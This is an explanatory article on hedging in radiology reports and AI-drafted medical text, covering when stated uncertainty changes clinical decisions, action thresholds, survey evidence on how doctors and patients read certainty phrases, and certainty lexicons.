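# When AI medical summaries should hedge, and when hedging itself causes harm

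## What a hedge is, and when stating doubt changes a decision

Medical documents often record uncertain findings, and the writer has to decide how firmly to state them. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, face this choice all the time. *Communicating uncertainty in the radiology report* (Bruno, Petscavage-Thomas and Abujudeh, 2017) describes considerable diagnostic doubt as a normal part of the job. AI systems now have to make the same choice, because they draft some radiology reports, summarise patient records, write up consultations and put results into plain language for patients.

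Suppose an adult has pain in the lower right of the abdomen, and a CT scan (a cross-sectional X-ray) shows an appendix with no air inside it and a borderline width of 7 mm. If the radiologist reports "Normal appendix," the referrer (the clinician who ordered the scan) will probably look for another cause of the pain. The radiologist could instead estimate the chance of appendicitis: "Appendicitis is unlikely, under a 10% chance. The appendix is borderline in width but nothing else points to inflammation." The referrer might then send the patient home with advice to come back if the pain gets worse, or examine the patient again in a few hours. A third option is to write "Acute appendicitis cannot be excluded." The referrer may then call a surgeon, order another test or do nothing, because the sentence fits a 2% chance of appendicitis as well as a 50% chance.

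The vague version comes from a real report, reproduced in *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* (Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 983 CT reports from a Bangkok hospital. Two radiologists who saw only the report's text, not the images, concluded that it was meant to describe a normal appendix. The researchers used this kind of re-reading to sort all the reports as negative, indeterminate or positive. Surgeons had operated on 3.1% of the patients with negative reports, 61.3% of those with indeterminate reports and 97.7% of those with positive ones. By subtraction, 20 of the 73 operations in the indeterminate group were on patients without appendicitis. This group made up 12% of the reports but accounted for half of all such operations in the series. Wording can't fully explain this, since patients in the indeterminate group also had wider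 appendices and far more signs of inflammation than patients with negative reports. But this is the group where a surgeon most needs to know how much doubt the radiologist had.

### Hedges and defensive hedges

A hedge is wording that weakens a claim, such as "possible", "may represent" or "cannot be excluded". It may or may not reflect real doubt. *Radiology reporting* (Brady, 2018) collects examples from decades of advice on style, including "borderline", "equivocal", "no definite" and "no gross". Even "no fracture identified" can work as a hedge, since the reader may wonder how thorough the search was.

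McCoubrie (2026), in *The rules of actionable reporting*, a review from October of that year, uses the word more narrowly. McCoubrie, a radiologist in Bristol, borrows an older definition of hedging as "an evasive statement to avoid the risk of commitment" and sets it against an appropriate expression of uncertainty. On this view, a radiologist who explains what is in doubt, and why, is not hedging at all. The distinction is a good one, but it depends on the writer's motive, which readers cannot see. It is easier to keep "hedge" for the wording itself and to speak of a defensive hedge when a writer adds one for self-protection and so expresses more doubt than he or she has. (Whether the protection is real is a question for the evidence from lawsuits.)

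Motives for hedging are also mixed in practice. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* lists real diagnostic doubt and fear of legal trouble alongside a wish to soften the news or to leave room for a later change of mind. These motives are hard to tell apart in a phrase like "clinical correlation recommended", which radiologists use to ask the referrer to interpret the images in light of the patient's symptoms. Brady notes that many clinicians particularly dislike the phrase, since they would do that anyway. In the Bangkok series, however, phrases of this kind appeared in 32.8% of the indeterminate reports, against 6.3% of the negative and 0.9% of the positive ones. Radiologists there used them mostly where the reading was in doubt, whereas pure habit would probably have spread them more evenly.

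Two further terms describe how the wording compares with the evidence, whatever the writer's motive. Over-specification means stating a finding more firmly or precisely than the evidence supports, and under-specification means stating it less firmly or precisely. A hedged sentence can still over-specify, as when a radiologist writes "probable" on evidence that only justifies "possible". Because a defensive hedge expresses more doubt than the writer has, an overconfident writer who adds one might match the evidence by accident.

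McCoubrie's complaint about vague reports is that they leave referrers unsure what to do, even when nothing in them is wrong. There are better ways to state doubt, and McCoubrie lists four:

- a certainty lexicon, which is a fixed list of phrases each tied to a stated range of probability (and which depends on readers taking the phrases as intended)
- a formal grading scheme, where one exists for the disease
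- discussion at a meeting of specialists
- free text in the impression, the concluding part of the report that says what the findings mean, phrased as the radiologist would put it to a colleague in person

McCoubrie prefers free text because few departments use lexicons, grading schemes cover few diseases and meetings have time for few cases. This is one radiologist's judgment after a literature review, and no trial of the four approaches supports it. The practical obstacles also seem different for AI, because a developer can enforce a lexicon in software more strictly than a department can among its staff.

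Brady quotes a shorter rule: "Get off the fence or explain why you are on it."

### Four kinds of AI text

The most ambitious AI text is a report drafted from the image itself. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied such a system in live use across a 12-hospital network. The model uses the X-ray, an earlier image for comparison, the reason for the examination and the radiologist's name to produce a draft within seconds, which the radiologist then edits. Including the name presumably lets the model pick up that radiologist's usual wording, including hedges. Radiologists finished reports 15.5% faster with the drafts, and colleagues who reviewed a sample of 800 reports, without knowing which had started as AI drafts, found no difference in clinical accuracy.

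The same study contains a likely case of over-specification. The researchers used the AI drafts to flag unexpected pneumothorax, which is air around the lung that can make it collapse. The system missed nine of the 33 cases that met its criteria and led the radiologist to contact the clinical team. Radiologists had described eight of the nine as "small", "suspected" or "uncertain", while the AI drafts for these patients stated that there was no significant pneumothorax. "Small" describes size, not doubt, and Huang and colleagues do not report how many cases received each description, so it is unclear how often the model reported no significant pneumothorax when the radiologist was unsure.

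Commercial versions are in development. The US Food and Drug Administration gives some promising devices a "breakthrough" designation, which does not permit their sale. Aidoc received it in June 2026 for a feature that drafts chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). Harrison.ai received it that November, but the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), describes its drafting software as investigational and not yet cleared.

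Other systems work from existing text. A record summary condenses notes, letters and results, for example when one clinician hands a patient over to another. Patient-friendly rewriting turns a clinical document into plain language for the patient. Researchers have studied this rewriting heavily, and the review *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* found 38 studies with 12,922 simplified reports. Simplifying a report can easily remove a hedge along with the jargon. *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification* lists poorly conveyed diagnostic uncertainty among the risks.

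An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes this way. In the 960 notes for which the vendor could supply editing data, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words, and they left 14.9% of the drafts unchanged. Most of a scribe's wording therefore enters the record unedited. Among other errors, physicians reported a draft that reduced an instruction to continue a medicine under certain conditions to "take for one month". Their rating form covered omissions, wrongly included material, invented material and bias. It had no item for certainty, so the pilot may not have counted cases where a "possible" diagnosis became a definite one.

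Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared AI scribe drafts with the finished notes from 200 consultations. Of the 713 edits they coded, 29 changed how certain a statement was. Clinicians often softened the draft, changing "due to" to "likely due to", or inserting "obvious" into a statement that the patient had no disease of the retina. Some of these edits probably corrected over-specification, but "no obvious disease" is also what a clinician would write as a defensive hedge. Guo and colleagues could not tell which edits were which, because they had no recordings of the consultations and did not ask clinicians for their reasons.

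### Passing on doubt and stating one's own

AI systems that write these texts have two separate duties, to pass on doubt that is already in the source and to state their own doubt. If a radiologist wrote "possible pneumonia", a summary should not turn it into "pneumonia". *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) uses this example to show what is at stake, since "possible" may lead to another scan, while the bare diagnosis may lead straight to treatment. The second duty applies when, for instance, a drafting model cannot tell a small pneumothorax from a fold of skin. The paper separates research on the two duties in much the same way, and its tests cover only doubt that was in the source.

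A system can do well at one duty and badly at the other. A summariser might copy every hedge faithfully but fail to flag its own uncertainty about which of two conflicting notes is correct. Another might judge its own reliability well but drop the radiologist's "possible" for brevity. How much each duty matters also depends on the task. When a system drafts a report from an image, nobody has yet stated any doubt about that image, so nearly all the doubt has to come from the system. For a record summary or a patient-friendly rewrite, most of the doubt that matters is already in the source text. An ambient scribe has to carry over the doctor's spoken "I think it's probably viral", and may also be uncertain about what was said.

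A doctor who reads "possible pneumonia" in an AI summary cannot tell whether the radiologist or the summariser was unsure. The doctor might order another scan to resolve the radiologist's doubt, but would open the original report to resolve the summariser's. Saying whose doubt it is ("the radiologist judged pneumonia possible") adds three words. It also helps if a later test has settled the question, when even an accurately copied "possible" would mislead.

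Patients also have a claim to hear about doubt. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, tells them to explain to patients when a diagnosis is uncertain. *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?* quotes this guidance and reports that doctors do not always follow it. If an AI rewrite drops a hedge, the doctor no longer decides whether the patient hears about the doubt.

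### The action threshold

Whether a hedge matters to a patient depends on what the referrer would do differently because of it. Pauker and Kassirer gave this question a mathematical form, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. A doctor must either treat or not treat, with no further test on offer, and the patient has the disease with probability p. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, compared with leaving that person untreated. Let H be the harm of treating someone who does not have it. Treatment gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p, so on average it does more good than harm when

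p × B > (1 − p) × H.

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (H + B) > H, and the break-even point is

p* = H / (H + B).

The action threshold is the probability of disease above which treating does more good than harm. It depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit. If the two are equal, the doctor should treat when the disease is more likely than not. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat at any probability above 10%.

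For a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, B is mostly the value of prompt, life-saving treatment, and H is mostly the risk of bleeding from blood thinners that the patient did not need. *Data-Efficient Language Model for Assessing Pulmonary Embolism Diagnostic Certainty From Radiology Reports* gives an example of a report that found no evidence of embolism "to the lobar level". This covers only the larger arteries, so the referrer has to guess whether the remaining chance of a clot in the smaller ones is above or below the threshold.

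Doctors can often order another test, a case Pauker and Kassirer analyzed in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, because the test's risks and false alarms would do more harm than good. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing, because a test would mainly add risk and falsely clear some sick patients. Between the two, the doctor should test and act on the result. The impression of a report may therefore have to indicate which of these three ranges the patient falls in, and "cannot be excluded" is compatible with all of them.

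Djulbegovic and colleagues concede that doctors have not used the model widely, in part because its thresholds often look implausible compared with what doctors actually do. The model also assumes that B and H stay the same whatever the probability of disease. That assumption fails when the disease is defined by the very event the treatment should prevent, such as a second clot. For those cases they derive a different rule, which is to treat when the patient's risk of the event exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the share of events that treatment prevents. The reader of a report still needs to know how a probability compares with a threshold, but these limits mean that a figure like 10% is only approximate.

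### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. H is 1 unit and B is 9, so the action threshold is 10%. One hundred patients each have a report that reads "cannot exclude" the disease. Fifty have a 2% risk and fifty have a 30% risk, but the referrer cannot tell the two groups apart from the reports. One patient in the low-risk group and 15 in the high-risk group turn out to be sick.

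| What the referrer does | Sick patients treated | Healthy patients treated | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treats everybody | 16 | 84 | 144 − 84 = 60 |
| Treats only the 30% group | 15 | 35 | 135 − 35 = 100 |

With the vague wording, the referrer can choose only between the first two options. The average risk of 16% is above the threshold, so the referrer should treat everybody, which is worth 60 units. Graded wording ("unlikely, about 2%" for some patients and "about 30%" for the others) makes the third option possible, which is worth 100. The extra 40 units come from not treating the low-risk group, where treatment would help one person and harm 49.

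How much harm the vague wording does depends on the circumstances. Suppose these patients mind the side effects twice as much, so that H is 2. The threshold rises to about 18%, above the 16% average, so a sensible referrer who reads the same vague sentence treats nobody. This yields 0 units, whereas graded wording would have yielded 65.

If H is 1 again, suppose there is also a second test, which is right 90% of the time for sick and healthy patients alike and does only 0.1 units of harm. Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds are then about 2.4% and 44%. Testing everybody and treating those who test positive is worth about 111 units, and testing only the high-risk group is worth 113, so vague wording loses almost nothing. If the test did as much harm as a needless treatment, though, it would not be worth doing for anyone, and the loss from vague wording would again be 40 units. Vagueness therefore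 does most damage where the next step is dangerous or irreversible, and much less where a low-risk, accurate test can resolve the doubt.

Writing "no disease" for the low-risk group and "disease present" for the high-risk group would also yield 100 units in this example, but this only works if the radiologist knows the referrer's threshold. A different referrer might be considering a riskier treatment with a threshold of 40%, and would then wrongly treat all fifty patients whose real risk is 30%. Graded wording lets each referrer apply his or her own threshold. A hedge helps when it lets the reader tell which side of a threshold the patient is on. If a patient's risk is between 1% and 3% and nobody would act below 10%, a hedge would not change the decision and would only give the referrer something to worry about.

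### The same split in real reports

The Bangkok appendicitis study closely resembles the invented example. Of the original reports, 152 were indeterminate, and 35.5% of those patients had appendicitis. The two radiologists who re-read the text moved 33 of these reports to the negative group and left 119 as indeterminate. By subtraction, one of the 33 patients had appendicitis (3%), compared with 53 of the 119 (44.5%). If the threshold for acting lies between those two rates, the two groups need different treatment, but the original impressions had put them in the same category. The written reports contained the information needed to separate them, so a summariser that copied only the vague line would have lost it.

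Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues suggest that imprecise wording may have led to some unnecessary operations. Their figures allow for at most 11 among the patients whose 33 reports re-reading could resolve. The negative group, including those 33, had 512 patients, and only 11 of them had operations without having appendicitis. Surgeons evidently did not rely on the impression alone. They could examine the patient, and they may have read the rest of the report. The invented example exaggerates the harm because its referrer has nothing but the words. It is closer to the truth for a clinician who reads an AI summary and never opens the original. The rate of one in 33 also rests on a single case, so the true rate in such patients could easily be several times higher.

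The study also shows why stating doubt accurately is not enough. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the statement proves true, so about 30% of the findings a writer puts at 30% should turn out to be real. The re-readers defined negative as under a 10% chance of appendicitis, indeterminate as 10–90% and positive as over 90%. The observed rates were 1.0%, 44.5% and 95.2%, each within its band. This hardly tested the middle band, which is so wide that almost any result would have passed. The original indeterminate reports, at 35.5%, would have passed too, even though they still included the 33 low-risk patients. In the invented example, a report that gave all one hundred patients a 16% risk would be perfectly calibrated but would still lead the referrer to treat 49 healthy people in the low-risk group.

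## Surveys of what doctors and patients take the phrases to mean

Graded wording helps referring clinicians only if they take a phrase to mean roughly what the radiologist meant. Most research on this uses questionnaires. In some, respondents rank phrases by certainty, and in others they assign each phrase a probability. The choice of method affects the results a good deal.

### Phrases that doctors agree on, and phrases they don't

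In 2003 Khorasani and colleagues asked radiologists and referring physicians to rank 15 common phrases from most to least certain. Farmer, Bourne and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports*, cite the survey as finding that the two groups agreed on only one phrase, "diagnostic of". According to *Factors Impacting the Use of Terminology to Convey Diagnostic Certainty*, radiologists agreed among themselves most often on "diagnostic of" and "unlikely". But in that later study, only 6% of the abdominal reports with any certainty phrase contained "diagnostic of", "represents" or "unlikely".

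Ranking is a hard test, because few people can put a dozen near-synonyms in a consistent order. Lakhani, Sundaram and colleagues made this objection in *How certain are radiologists* and instead asked their fellow radiologists at a Philadelphia hospital to sort 26 terms into five probability ranges: over 90%, about 75%, about 50%, about 25% and under 10%. Of the 107 they approached, 54 did so. When the ranges were scored from 5 for the highest to 1 for the lowest, "diagnostic of" averaged 4.95, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.21. Everyone put "very unlikely" in the lowest range. For most other terms the standard deviation was between 0.4 and 0.7, so people who disagreed were usually one range apart. This is much better agreement than the 2003 result suggests, though one range can still be the difference between 25% and 50%.

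Grant, O'Reilly and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Speaking the Same Language?*, asked 32 radiologists and 42 emergency physicians at one academic institution to assign 18 phrases to five probability categories. The two departments differed significantly on only one phrase, "compatible with", which radiologists took to mean a higher probability than emergency physicians did. This is the best evidence against the view that radiologists and referring doctors understand the phrases differently, although a survey of 74 people could easily miss moderate differences.

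"Compatible with" has a poor record elsewhere too. In pathology, where doctors examine tissue instead of scans, Gibson, McKinnon and Bentley (2022), in *Communicating certainty in pathology reports*, found the weakest agreement on "compatible with" and "suspicious for", and the strongest on "diagnostic of" and "consistent with". Radiology's experience with "consistent with" is less happy. Rosenkrantz, Kiritsy and Kim even titled a 2014 paper on how clinicians take such expressions *How "consistent" is "consistent"?*

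Lists of good and bad phrases deserve some suspicion, however. *Radiology Reports* (Whitehead, Forbess and Lee, 2013), a poster at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America, described a survey of 33 radiologists and 67 other people, from medical students to senior doctors. Respondents gave a percentage range for each of 36 words and phrases. The two groups mostly agreed on 26 and disagreed on ten, including "probable", "suggestive of" and even "normal". HealthManagement's *Radiology Reports* (2017) summarises a later journal version, which has the same numbers of respondents but 11 disputed items. Only "evidence of", "normal" and "mildly limited" appear on both lists. The later list omits "probable" and adds "diagnostic of", for example, and neither account explains the change. If both lists came from the same 100 questionnaires, neither is much of a guide to which phrases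 a writer should avoid.

### "Cannot exclude"

"Not excluded", the phrase that caused trouble in the appendicitis example, had the widest spread of all 26 terms in the Philadelphia survey, with an average of 1.56 and a standard deviation of 0.74. The average lies between "under 10%" and "about 25%". The spread is too wide for every radiologist to have chosen one of those two answers, so some must have put the phrase at about 50% or higher.

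In *Differing Interpretations of Report Terminology Between Primary Care Physicians and Radiologists*, Gunn, Tuttle and colleagues (2016) gave primary care physicians and radiologists a hypothetical report with ten different phrasings and asked how likely it was that the patient had metastatic disease (cancer that has spread). The options were 0–25%, 26–50%, 51–75%, 76–99% and 100%. A high proportion of both groups chose the lowest option for "cannot exclude". The abstract describes this as 0%, but the option went up to 25%, so these doctors may not have thought the phrase meant that the patient had no metastatic disease.

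When a different group of radiologists answered a similar question with the same answer ranges, the median answer for "cannot be excluded" was 26–50%, so at least half of them put the chance of cancer above a quarter. A referrer who acts when the chance reaches 10% would act if they took the phrase to mean 30% but not if they took it to mean 5%, and these surveys include many doctors with low interpretations and many with high ones.

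Doctors disagree almost as much about "may represent." Those surveyed by Gunn and colleagues often put it in the lowest box too, while the Philadelphia radiologists placed it almost exactly at 50%. Part of the gap may come from the surveys' different answer options, since a respondent who thinks "somewhere in the lower half" has to choose differently on each form.

### What patients make of the same words

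The radiologists who gave the 26–50% answer were part of a study comparing radiologists with patients, which Marina Mityul presented in 2016 (Ridley, 2016, *For the patient's sake, radiology reports must be clear*). Mityul's team invited 138 outpatients who were waiting for scans and 133 radiologists, and 115 of the outpatients and 59 of the radiologists answered. The two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten phrases. Two thirds of the patients had a college education, so a less educated group might find the phrases even harder.

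Radiologists mostly took the phrases to express more certainty than patients did. On a scale from 1 (the lowest box) to 5 (certainty), radiologists gave "consistent with metastatic disease" an average score of around 4 and "may represent metastatic disease" around 2.5. Patients scored both at around 2.6. A patient who reads "consistent with" in an online report may therefore think the doctor is only raising a possibility when the doctor is nearly sure.

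Patients' median estimate of the likelihood conveyed by "probably metastatic disease" was 100%. On average, they scored it higher than "diagnostic for metastatic disease", which radiologists treat as the firmest phrase. This may be because "probably" is an ordinary word and "diagnostic for" is not, so patients gave a middling answer to the phrase they did not know.

If an AI system rewrites "consistent with" as "may be" for patients, it repeats their misreading and understates the radiologist's confidence. "Probably" might be the best translation, because these patients gave it about the same average score as the radiologists gave "consistent with". One survey of 115 people about one disease is too little evidence to build a product on, but a developer could cheaply repeat the test with the wording its system produces.

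"Cannot be excluded" also worried patients slightly more than radiologists. The median for both groups was 26–50%, but the patients' average was higher, at roughly 2.2 compared with 1.8.

### Averages and individuals

Many of these comparisons are between groups, and two groups can match on average even when their members misunderstand each other. Suppose half of all radiologists use "possible" to mean 20% and the other half use it to mean 60%, and referrers are split the same way. Both groups average 40%, so comparing the averages shows no difference. But for half of all reports, the radiologist and the referrer will take the word to mean different things, and the patient depends on those two people understanding each other.

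da Silva, Mendes and colleagues (2022), in *Communication in radiology*, report something close to this at a cancer centre in São Paulo. They asked 56 radiologists and 50 other doctors to place ten terms on a scale from 1 (most against a diagnosis) to 10 (most in favour). The group averages were close. "Unlikely" scored 2.66 among radiologists and 2.85 among the others, and "compatible" 9.21 and 9.24. But individual agreement was poor, with a kappa of 0.10 to 0.35. (Kappa is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce, and 1 when they agree perfectly.) Individual radiologists placed "unlikely" anywhere from 1 to 8, and "indeterminate" anywhere from 1 to 10.

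If scores for "unlikely" follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen radiologist and a randomly chosen referrer will differ by about 1.9 points on average, ten times the gap between the group averages. This is a rough estimate based on the published standard deviations.

Kappa on a ten-point scale may understate agreement, since it can count an 8 and a 9 as a disagreement. A few of the extreme answers may also be careless. They do not seem to come from people who read the scale upside down, because those people would have scored "suspicious" low as well, and no radiologist scored it below 6. Of the 50 "referring physicians", 14 were pathologists, anaesthetists or nuclear medicine doctors, who probably act on fewer of these reports than surgeons or oncologists do.

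Radiologists also differ in the phrases they would choose. Shinagare, Lacson and colleagues (2019), in *Radiologist Preferences, Agreement, and Variability in Phrases Used to Convey Diagnostic Certainty*, offered 16 phrases to 239 radiologists at one hospital, and 142 of them picked a favourite for each of six levels of certainty. The most popular phrase for intermediate likelihood was "may represent", with 50.7% of the votes, and for high likelihood it was "most likely", with only 31.0%. Overall agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like kappa, was 0.217.

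That figure does not necessarily mean that doctors misunderstand each other. Someone who would write "likely" can still understand a colleague who writes "most likely", and the researchers found that the phrases fell into six clusters of similar strength. It is more worrying that the most popular phrase for 100% confidence, "consistent with" (45.1%), is one that Mityul's patients could not tell from "may represent".

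### Fixing the meanings in advance

One remedy is a certainty lexicon, such as the five-level one that radiologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York developed in 2009. *How sure are you, doctor?* (Panicek and Hricak, 2016) describes it. The hospital includes the list in every radiology report so that readers do not have to remember it. The table compares the lexicon with the survey answers. The Philadelphia column gives the box nearest the average score, and the last two columns give medians.

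| Phrase | Lexicon (Panicek and Hricak) | Philadelphia radiologists (Lakhani and colleagues) | Mityul's radiologists (Ridley) | Mityul's patients (Ridley) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "diagnostic of" or "for" | not included | over 90% | 100% | 76–99% |
| "consistent with" | over 90% | over 90% | 76–99% | 51–75% |
| "probable" or "probably" | about 75% | about 75% | 76–99% | 100% |
| "suspicious for" | about 75% | about 75% | 51–75% | 26–50% |
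| "possible" or "possibly" | about 50% | about 50% | not asked | not asked |
| "may represent" | not included | about 50% | 26–50% | 51–75% |
| "less likely" | about 25% | not asked | not asked | not asked |
| "unlikely" | under 10% | about 25% | not asked | not asked |
| "cannot be excluded" or "not excluded" | not included | between under 10% and about 25% | 26–50% | 26–50% |

The lexicon mostly matches how the Philadelphia radiologists already understood the phrases. The exception is "unlikely", which the lexicon puts below 10%. It is one of the phrases with the best record for agreement, but its average score of 1.84 and small spread imply that about five in six of those radiologists put it at about 25%, and the rest at under 10%. A referrer who has the lexicon to hand will read "unlikely" as intended. If an AI summary copies the word but leaves out the definition, the next reader could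 take the risk to be more than double what was intended, and above a 10% threshold.

Without an agreed list, researchers have to classify phrases by their own judgment. In the Bangkok appendicitis study, Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues counted "likely" as a positive report and "probable" as an indeterminate one. The Philadelphia radiologists scored "likely" and "probably" nearly the same, at 3.67 and 3.70.

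Wibmer, Vargas and colleagues (2014) studied how Sloan Kettering radiologists reported whether prostate cancer had grown through the capsule around the gland, a question relevant to surgery. Before the lexicon, the radiologists used 49 different expressions, though Vargas (2015) later gave the number as 38 in *US perspective*. Afterwards, they used the five approved terms in 85% of reports, and in the rest they described only where the tumour lay relative to the capsule.

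Wibmer and colleagues also compared the reports with the removed tissue. The lexicon's terms had an area under the curve of 0.85, which means that about 85% of the time, counting ties as half, a patient whose cancer had spread through the capsule would get a term expressing more certainty of spread than a patient whose cancer had not. This is a respectable result, but it only tests whether the terms come in the right order. The figure would be the same if "possible" meant 15% instead of 50%. Panicek and Hricak helped write the poster, so they were testing their own scheme, and nobody asked the surgeons whether they understood the new reports better.

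Training alone can change wording too, at least for a while. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* describes a hospital in Karachi where staff attended a session on certainty phrases. Such phrases fell from about two per report in a sample of 40 reports to just under one in a sample of 50, and averaged a little over one after a second session 19 months later. The share that expressed high probability rose from 28% to 46%. The paper presents this as an improvement, and it may be one, but the study did not check the reports against the patients' final diagnoses, and radiologists who had merely learned to sound surer would have produced the same figures.

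### Scoring systems

BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's system for breast imaging, ties each category to a recommended action as well as a probability. Category 3, "probably benign", means at most a 2% chance of cancer and usually leads to an early repeat scan. Category 4, "suspicious", covers everything from there up to 95% and leads to a biopsy, and category 5 covers the rest. A band from 2% to 95% would be useless as a description of doubt. It works in BI-RADS because nearly everyone in the band needs the same next step, so the reader does not have to compare a vague phrase with a private threshold. (Radiologists can also subdivide the category.)

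Similar systems exist for prostate and lung cancer. *Factors Impacting the Use of Terminology to Convey Diagnostic Certainty* cites research in which standardised reporting reduced ambiguity for particular examinations, but notes that probability is hard to express for findings outside these few cancers. A headache or a swollen abdomen has too many possible causes for such a system, and the right next step depends on which one the doctor suspects.

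In the Bangkok study, Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues applied a scoring scheme for appendicitis based on the width of the appendix and three signs of inflammation. The scheme put 46.1% of patients in the two uncertain categories with a cut-off of 6 mm, and 27.9% with a cut-off of 7 mm. The radiologists' own impressions were indeterminate in only 15.5%, so they evidently used information that the scheme left out. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the scheme, since the researchers took the signs from written reports and counted any sign the radiologist had not mentioned as absent. Still, a system that turned measured features into standard phrases could easily hedge more than the doctors it was meant to help.

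### Why some radiologists resist

In São Paulo, 86% of the referring doctors and 68% of the radiologists called a standard lexicon a great idea. Most of the other radiologists said "maybe" and would use it where they thought it plausible, and only two rejected it. Da Silva and colleagues report that the change to a standard lexicon took five years at Sloan Kettering, and that experienced radiologists there were less accepting of it. At da Silva's own hospital, trainees and specialists were equally willing to use one.

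The objections have some substance. Vargas supports lexicons but warns against accepting standardised reports as dogma, since an accurate free-text report is more useful than a tidy one with a mistake. A fixed phrase also omits the reason for the doubt. "Possible fracture, but the patient moved during the scan" is a reason to repeat the scan, while "possible fracture, in a spot where old injuries look the same" is a reason to examine the patient, yet both would be given the same 50% under a lexicon. A radiologist can still add the reason, but a scheme that rewards using the approved word might discourage it.

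Professional guidance offers limited help. Farmer and colleagues found that only three of six national and international reporting guidelines discussed confidence or certainty. The UK's Royal College of Radiologists wants the degree of doubt "clearly indicated". The Australian and New Zealand college warns against vague modifiers such as "possibly represents". None of the passages Farmer and colleagues quote assigns a probability to a phrase.

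### Words or numbers

If "unlikely" means 25% to one doctor and under 10% to another, the writer could give the percentage instead. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality recommends this for conversations with patients. Its *Embracing Uncertainty* gives the example of an 80-year-old with swollen legs who asks for a blood test for heart failure. The doctor replies that someone like the patient has about a 2% chance of the condition, and that an abnormal result would raise it to about 8%. "Unlikely" would describe both figures, so using the word instead would not explain why the test is not worth doing.

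Readers also don't need a key to interpret a number. If someone copies "about 8%" from a report into a summary and then into a letter, the last reader still sees the same figure. Numbers also let people check the writer's calibration later.

The main argument against using numbers is that the writer may not have one in mind. MIT's *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists' diagnostic reports* quotes a researcher named Wang, who points out that a person who says "likely" is not necessarily thinking of an exact probability such as 75%. A radiologist required to give a figure might invent one, and "72%" would then be too precise even if "likely" was fair. Wang's team instead represents each phrase as a spread of probabilities taken from earlier surveys of radiologists. This helps researchers measure how reliable the phrases are, but it makes radiologists' disagreement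 part of each phrase's definition, and a referring clinician still has to decide about one patient.

A rougher number avoids some of the false precision. In AuntMinnie's *Radiology reports prone to language variability*, a researcher named Reiner suggests that radiologists score their certainty from 1 to 5. But readers need a key to interpret a bare "4", just as they do for "probable". Writing the phrase and its range together, as in "unlikely (under 10%)", seems better than either, because the reader gets the range even if the key is missing. The range still has to be right, whether a radiologist or an AI system writes it. These surveys don't show whether referrers treat a printed 10% more consistently than "unlikely", because they asked people to turn phrases into probabilities, not to act on a given probability.

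### Context and behaviour

Most respondents judged the phrases on a form, without a patient or scan to consider. Chapman, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring How Perceived Meanings of Uncertainty Cues Differs*, tested whether this matters. Three radiologists, a very small sample, assigned probabilities to isolated phrases and later to 321 real sentences containing them. The probabilities were on average only 0.024 higher for the sentences, a difference that could easily be chance. But an average shift near zero can hide changes in both directions, and individual radiologists tended to change their scores for the phrases they had disagreed about in isolation.

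How doctors interpret a phrase may depend more on the disease than on the sentence. At Stanford, A.J. Yun paired the 11 most common modifiers from 250 chest X-ray reports with either heart failure or lung cancer. Twenty radiologists and 20 internists assigned each combination a percentage probability. Diagnostic Imaging's *Communication emphasis churns lexicon polemics* reports that doctors took the same words to mean a higher probability of heart failure than of cancer. They may have been allowing for how common each disease is, or assuming that radiologists mention cancer on weaker evidence. The percentages that Gunn's and Mityul's respondents gave for metastatic cancer may therefore not apply to a fracture or pneumonia. Chapman and colleagues had little chance of seeing such an effect because all their sentences came from CT scans for suspected clots in the lung.

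None of these surveys followed real patients, so they cannot show that a misread phrase led to a wrong treatment. The closest evidence is a 2017 survey by Rosenkrantz on how to word incidental findings, which the Karachi paper cites. The likelihood of follow-up imaging was 75% when the report read "most likely a cyst, although tumor not excluded", and 2% when it read "benign cyst". But the two wordings differ in meaning, so a sensible doctor should respond to them differently, and the survey does not show how many of the extra scans would have been mistakes.

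A referrer puzzled by a phrase can telephone the radiologist, and da Silva and colleagues recommend direct contact whenever the content of a report is in question. This works less well when a summariser added the phrase, because the radiologist did not choose it.

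## Studies of how often radiologists hedge and how well their words match outcomes

Hospitals store reports as text, so researchers can count the hedges in real reports instead of surveying radiologists about phrases. In *Between Always and Never*, Callen, Dupont and colleagues (2020) used software to search the impressions of 642,569 reports that 171 radiologists signed at one academic centre between 2011 and 2015. The software looked for about 50 terms, including "likely", "could", "equivocal" and "no definite", and found at least one in 33.8% of the reports.

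Individual radiologists used hedging terms in 20% to 55% of their reports. Some of this variation reflects the kind of work they do. Chest and abdominal specialists used the terms in about 55% and 54% of reports, and general radiologists, who mostly read plain X-rays, used them in 29.5%. But rates also varied within specialties. The radiologists didn't all read the same scans, so harder cases could still explain part of the remaining variation.

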